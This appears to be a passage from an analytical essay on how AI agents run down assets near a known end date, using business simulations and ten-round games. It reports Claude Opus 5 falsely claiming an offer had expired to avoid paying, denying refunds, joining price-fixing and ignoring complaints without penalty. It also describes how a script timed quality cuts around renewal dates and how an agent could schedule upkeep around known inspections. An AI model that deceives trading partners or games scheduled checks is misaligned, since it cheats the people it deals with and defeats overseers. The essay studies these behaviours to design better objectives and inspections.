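These are planned amounts, and Chen and colleagues do not report what the agent spent. But the plan follows the same logic as the pump repair. Good support helps the score mainly by keeping a customer until the next payment, so it is worth less as fewer payments remain.

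It is less clear that a permanent owner would have kept spending. By the script's figures, a renewing customer pays about $167 a month, of which about $16 is left after unpaid bills and the cost of the customer's computing. If 85% of the company's 7,061 customers renewed, as in the script's middle forecast, that would leave about $97,000 a month, while operations at the first week's rate would cost $150,000. A permanent owner would also have had to change something, perhaps by charging more or spending less on support.

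### Competitors, or the score?

Competition in the simulated market could also explain the lost customers. Rival companies launch better products at irregular intervals, raising the quality customers expect, and the launches tend to get bigger as the run goes on. When Chen and colleagues removed the rivals in a test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the task became much easier.

This probably explains much of what happened to Claude Opus 4.8. On day 231, a script it wrote found that none of the customers in one group of about 10,600 who had come up for renewal had stayed. With more than 200 days left, a new customer could still have made at least six payments, so the end date gave the agent little reason to let the business run down. A permanent owner facing the same losses might have closed the company too.

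The end date is a better explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol. A customer who joined on day 420 could make at most three payments before the end, worth $48 at Claude Fable 5's margin of $16 a month, so it would not make sense to spend more than that on winning the customer. GPT-5.6 Sol set its own prices and may have earned more per customer, but the end date would still limit what a new customer was worth. Its customer numbers fell gradually, so it must have stopped replacing the customers it lost some time before day 420.

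The agent still did what its instructions asked. Its task was to finish with as much cash as possible, and nobody takes over the company when the simulation ends after day 500. An agent that kept up an unprofitable service for an imaginary successor would have misunderstood the task. Chevron's decision to stop drilling at Erawan, by contrast, left a real successor with less gas.

Nor was planning for the end what produced a high score. The fixed rules spent $6,950 a day on product development and advertising and had no provision for cutting back as the end approached. Stopping that spending for the last 30 days would have saved at most about $210,000, or 1.3% of the final cash. The agents lost far more through mistakes earlier in the run. (Chen and colleagues chose the rules from 24 versions by trying each on the same simulated market, so the rules had an advantage.)

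### Unsold stock on the last day

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates another business, but its score includes a closing value. An agent runs a vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It orders drinks and snacks from wholesalers, stocks the machine and sets prices. The score is the agent's net worth, which includes its cash, money still in the machine and unsold stock at the wholesale price.

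Andon Labs, the company behind the test, later released a second version. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that this version has a single score, the agent's money balance at the end of a simulated year. Slides from an Andon Labs talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), also give the score as the balance after 365 days.

The change matters most in the last week. In one run of the first version, an agent that was selling six or seven cans of an energy drink a day ordered 60 at $1.95 each, or $117. Suppose the machine sells six cans a day at $3 each and five days remain. The agent will take in $90 and have 30 cans left, which cost $58.50. The first version counts those cans at cost, so the order adds $31.50 to the score. If only money counts, the order loses $27, and the agent should order fewer cans or none. Under the money-only rule, the full order recovers its cost only if at least six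 and a half days remain, whereas a permanent owner would order the 60 cans on any day of the year.

The first version also shows how a closing value can go wrong. In the run with the highest net worth, the agent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) kept buying new products when it should have restocked the machine from its storage. This did not lower its score, because unsold products counted at the price the agent had paid, whether or not anybody would ever buy them. Pigou's objection to refunding tenants' spending also applies here.

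Comparing the published scores of the two versions cannot isolate how much the closing value changes the agents' conduct, because the versions also differ in other ways. Runs of the first version stopped after 2,000 messages, so they ended on different dates. The second version added dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds.

### Backing out of a purchase the day before the end

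In July 2026 Andon Labs reported on a competitive form of the second version, in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on the same street. *Your AI Will Cheat on Its Own Test*, by the consultant Stratta (2026), retells one episode from that report. On 6 August in the simulation, Claude Opus 5 offered to buy its rivals' surplus water at 60 cents a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted and shipped 150 bottles before being paid.

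Two days later, with the run due to end on 9 August, Claude Opus 5 worked out that it could not resell the water in time. It emailed to withdraw the offer and refuse payment, claiming that the offer had expired. The offer had no expiry date, and the water was already in Claude's storage. The next morning Claude reversed its decision and paid the $90.

The deadline clearly prompted the email. Under the first version's rule, the water would have been valued at the $90 it cost, so the agent would have had no reason to regret the purchase. But it would still have gained $90 by keeping the water without paying. A closing value can therefore stop an agent from neglecting an asset near the end, but it does not stop the agent from cheating the people it trades with.

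Claude Opus 5 treated customers badly throughout the year, not only at the end. According to Stratta, it approved about 10% of refund requests and paid out $8.54 over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the same objective and end date, approved about 71% and paid $655. The two tied for first place. Andon Labs estimated that refusing refunds was worth a few hundred dollars at most, compared with a record average balance of about $11,000 in the single-player test.

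### The last round of a ten-round game

Simple games measure this difference between models more cleanly. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player always scores more in a single round by defecting. Over many rounds, a player may cooperate to keep the other cooperating, but that reason no longer applies in the last round.

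*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers. Its final-round analysis covers 7,668 ten-round sequences in cooperation games, and the instructions told the models how many rounds there would be.

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | Not reported | 57% |
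| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 87% | Above 54% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | Below 3% | Below 3% | Below 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro behaves like Costello and Kaffine's lobster concession holder, who takes an ordinary catch every year until the last and then takes everything. GPT-5 Nano behaves more like an owner who immediately harvests all of a slow-growing stock, however long the term. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates in the last round far more often than people, who do so about 10% to 20% of the time.

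Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 may value cooperation as an end in itself, but also allows that the model may fail to reason back from the last round. The data also fit a third explanation, that the model was copying its opponent's last move and ignoring the end date. It cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and under 5% of the time after its opponent had defected. If its opponents cooperated in about 59% of ninth rounds, this pattern alone would produce the 57% cooperation rate in the tenth.

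The individual figures are also uncertain because the leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played each game only once against each opponent, and those opponents followed fixed strategies. The drop from over half to zero in a single round is still hard to attribute to chance, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell to zero.

Older models also showed some end-of-game defection. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) reports a shift towards defection at the end of ten-round games with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large.

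Small models seem to ignore a stated last round. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of one open model, Qwen 2.5. Groups of four agents played a ten-round game in which each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returned 0.4 to every member, so the group received 1.6 in total but the contributor was left 0.6 worse off. Human players' contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens a round, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose slightly, even when the instructions pointed out the final round.

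Only the largest model that Teo tested responded to the length of the game, contributing 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when the game could continue indefinitely than when it had a fixed end. Teo suggests that defecting in the last round may be an ability that appears in more capable models. If so, a small model's steady behavior near an end date is weak evidence of how a stronger one will behave.

### A closing value in the objective

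A firm that used an agent to run a toll road or a hospital would have to choose the agent's objective. If the objective were cash at the end date, the agent would turn down the pump repair with two years left, as a human holder would. Adding a closing value of at least 49 for a repaired pump to the objective would reverse that decision.

The firm has little reason to include a closing value for the asset in the agent's objective unless the grantor pays for the asset's condition at handover. If the contract pays nothing for returning a pump in good condition, an objective that counts only cash serves the firm well, and the agent will run down the pump on the firm's behalf. A closing value can therefore make the agent take account of a payment in the contract, but it cannot replace that payment.

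The closing value also has to track what the asset is worth to the next holder. In the simulated software company, a customer who yields $16 a month before support costs and has an 85% chance of renewing each month is worth about $90 in future payments. If the closing value were $200 a customer, the agent would gain by spending $150 to win each new customer in the last week, and the successor would inherit customers worth less than they had cost. An agent that can test thousands of plans in a script would probably discover that the closing value was too high faster than a human manager would.

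A firm could also tell the agent to look after the asset as a permanent owner would. Unlike a human franchisee, the agent would not lose income by following this instruction. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cites research in which a clear instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst conduct in all the models tested. However, an agent might not follow an instruction about upkeep if it also had a cash target. Claude Opus 5, for example, noted that price-fixing was illegal but later joined price-fixing schemes.

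### Renewal that the agent will never see

Conditional renewal discourages run-down only if the holder values the next term. A 31% chance of renewal was enough for the lobster holder on a 20-year concession, but an agent that has to maximise cash by the end date would not respond even to guaranteed renewal, because nothing after that date counts towards its goal.

This can hurt the firm as well as the grantor. Suppose the pump repair raises the firm's chance of winning a next term worth 393 by 20 percentage points. The repair costs 100 and is worth 135 to the firm, 56 in savings and 79 in better prospects of renewal. The agent counts only the savings, so it skips the repair. The firm could fix this by adding the value of renewal to the agent's objective. If the grantor announces its decision before the end date, the firm could instead give the agent credit at that point.

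Another option is to never give the agent an end date. Repetto's rolling term, under which a logging company that follows the rules always has 20 or 30 years left, would remove the end date for both the firm and the agent. The games suggest that this would help with a model like Gemini 3 Pro, which cooperated in most games until the final round, but would do little with one like GPT-5 Nano. Leaving the date out of the agent's instructions is a weaker option, since an agent that manages a concession will probably read the contract.

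The firm may also change models during the term. Affonso found that cooperation in OpenAI's small models fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8% to 57%. A grantor that approved an agent at the start of a 25-year concession would know little about a different model running the asset in year 24. It would need to approve each replacement, or at least test how the new model handles the final year.

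### Inspecting an agent's work

Agents should be easier to inspect than a PFI company that keeps surveyors out of parts of a school, because agents leave files behind. Anyone who had opened Claude Fable 5's script on day 469 would have seen the planned cuts a month before the end. A grantor could require access to such files in the contract.

The same script shows how an agent could work around an inspector who comes on a known date. The simulated company's software runs on an AI model, and the agent chooses how good a model to pay for. In week 70, when only 325 customers were due to decide whether to renew, the script switched to a much cheaper model. It assumed only 8% of them would stay. By its figures, the switch would save about $130,000 in computing costs and lose about $40,000 in payments. The script switched back to the better model in week 71, when 2,300 customers were due.

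A permanent owner might do the same in a slow week, so this is not necessarily run-down. But an agent that plans quality around when customers decide could also plan maintenance around when surveyors visit. Random checks, which Quérou and colleagues recommend for shared fish stocks, would make this much harder. Continuous records from the lifts and boilers would also help, as long as the agent cannot edit them.

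Inspection also needs consequences if it is to change how an agent treats an asset. In the Vending-Bench competition, agents could report problems to a management address, which always sent the automatic reply, "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon." TechRepublic reports that nobody ever intervened. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. The same reasoning would lead an agent to ignore a surveyor's report that had no effect on its objective.

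Testing an agent before the award may not be enough. Stratta notes that Anthropic rated Claude Opus 5 better behaved than its recent models in its own checks, in the same month that Andon Labs found it fixing prices and breaking truces. A useful test would need to simulate the final months of a concession, with the real objective and payments.

### Retention money that belongs to someone else

Even if the grantor withholds enough money to make neglect unprofitable, the loss would fall on the firm that deployed the agent. The agent responds to that loss only if its objective includes it, and the timing of the loss can easily keep it out.

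Suppose the buyer of the simulated company holds back $100,000 and will release it on day 530 if most of the customers are still there. Keeping operations spending at $35,000 a week for the last five weeks would cost $63,000 more than Claude Fable 5's plan. A firm that expected this spending to secure the $100,000 would keep it up and come out $37,000 ahead. An agent with a cash target for day 500 would make the cuts, because the $100,000 would arrive 30 days too late to count. The firm could solve this by adding whatever the buyer later releases to the agent's final score.

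A firm that has been through one handback will probably know to do this. A firm in its first handback may discover the problem only when the grantor keeps the money, after the agent has finished its task. The firm's agents may have the same objective at all its other sites, so one mistake could lead to neglect at all of them. A firm that expects to close after handback, like the project company in Stoke-on-Trent, may not care.

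### An experiment that would settle it

Running the same CEO-Bench task with and without a closing value in the score would be the simplest way to test how much of the late neglect comes from the scoring. The published runs are a poor starting point because two of GPT-5.6 Sol's three runs went bankrupt around day 190, leaving no final weeks to study.

The experiment could instead use the fixed rules to run the company to day 400, then give every agent the same healthy business for the last 100 days. The simulator can repeat the same random events in each run, which allows close comparisons. On day 500 the fixed rules would take over again for another 100 days. The cash they earned would measure the condition the agent left the company in, which none of the published scores measure.

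Each model would do three versions of the task. The first would score only the cash held on day 500. The second would add a fair price for each remaining customer. The third would score only cash but would not state an end date. Each explanation predicts a different set of results.

| If late neglect comes from | Cash only | Cash plus closing value | Cash only, no stated end date |
|---|---|---|---|
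| Competitors | Customers leave | Customers leave | Customers leave |
| The score | Customers leave | Customers stay | Customers stay |
| A habit of defecting near a known end | Customers leave | Customers leave | Customers stay |

The last row would worry a grantor most, because it would mean that paying for the asset's condition does not protect the asset from that model. Thirty runs of each version would give a much firmer answer than the original study's three runs per model. Claude Fable 5's best 500-day run cost $265 in model fees, so ninety 100-day runs would cost about $4,800 if fees were spread evenly over the days.

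Another useful test would be to set the closing value too high on purpose. If the agents then bought customers at a loss in the last week, a real grantor would need to cap what it pays for late improvements or have someone independent value them.
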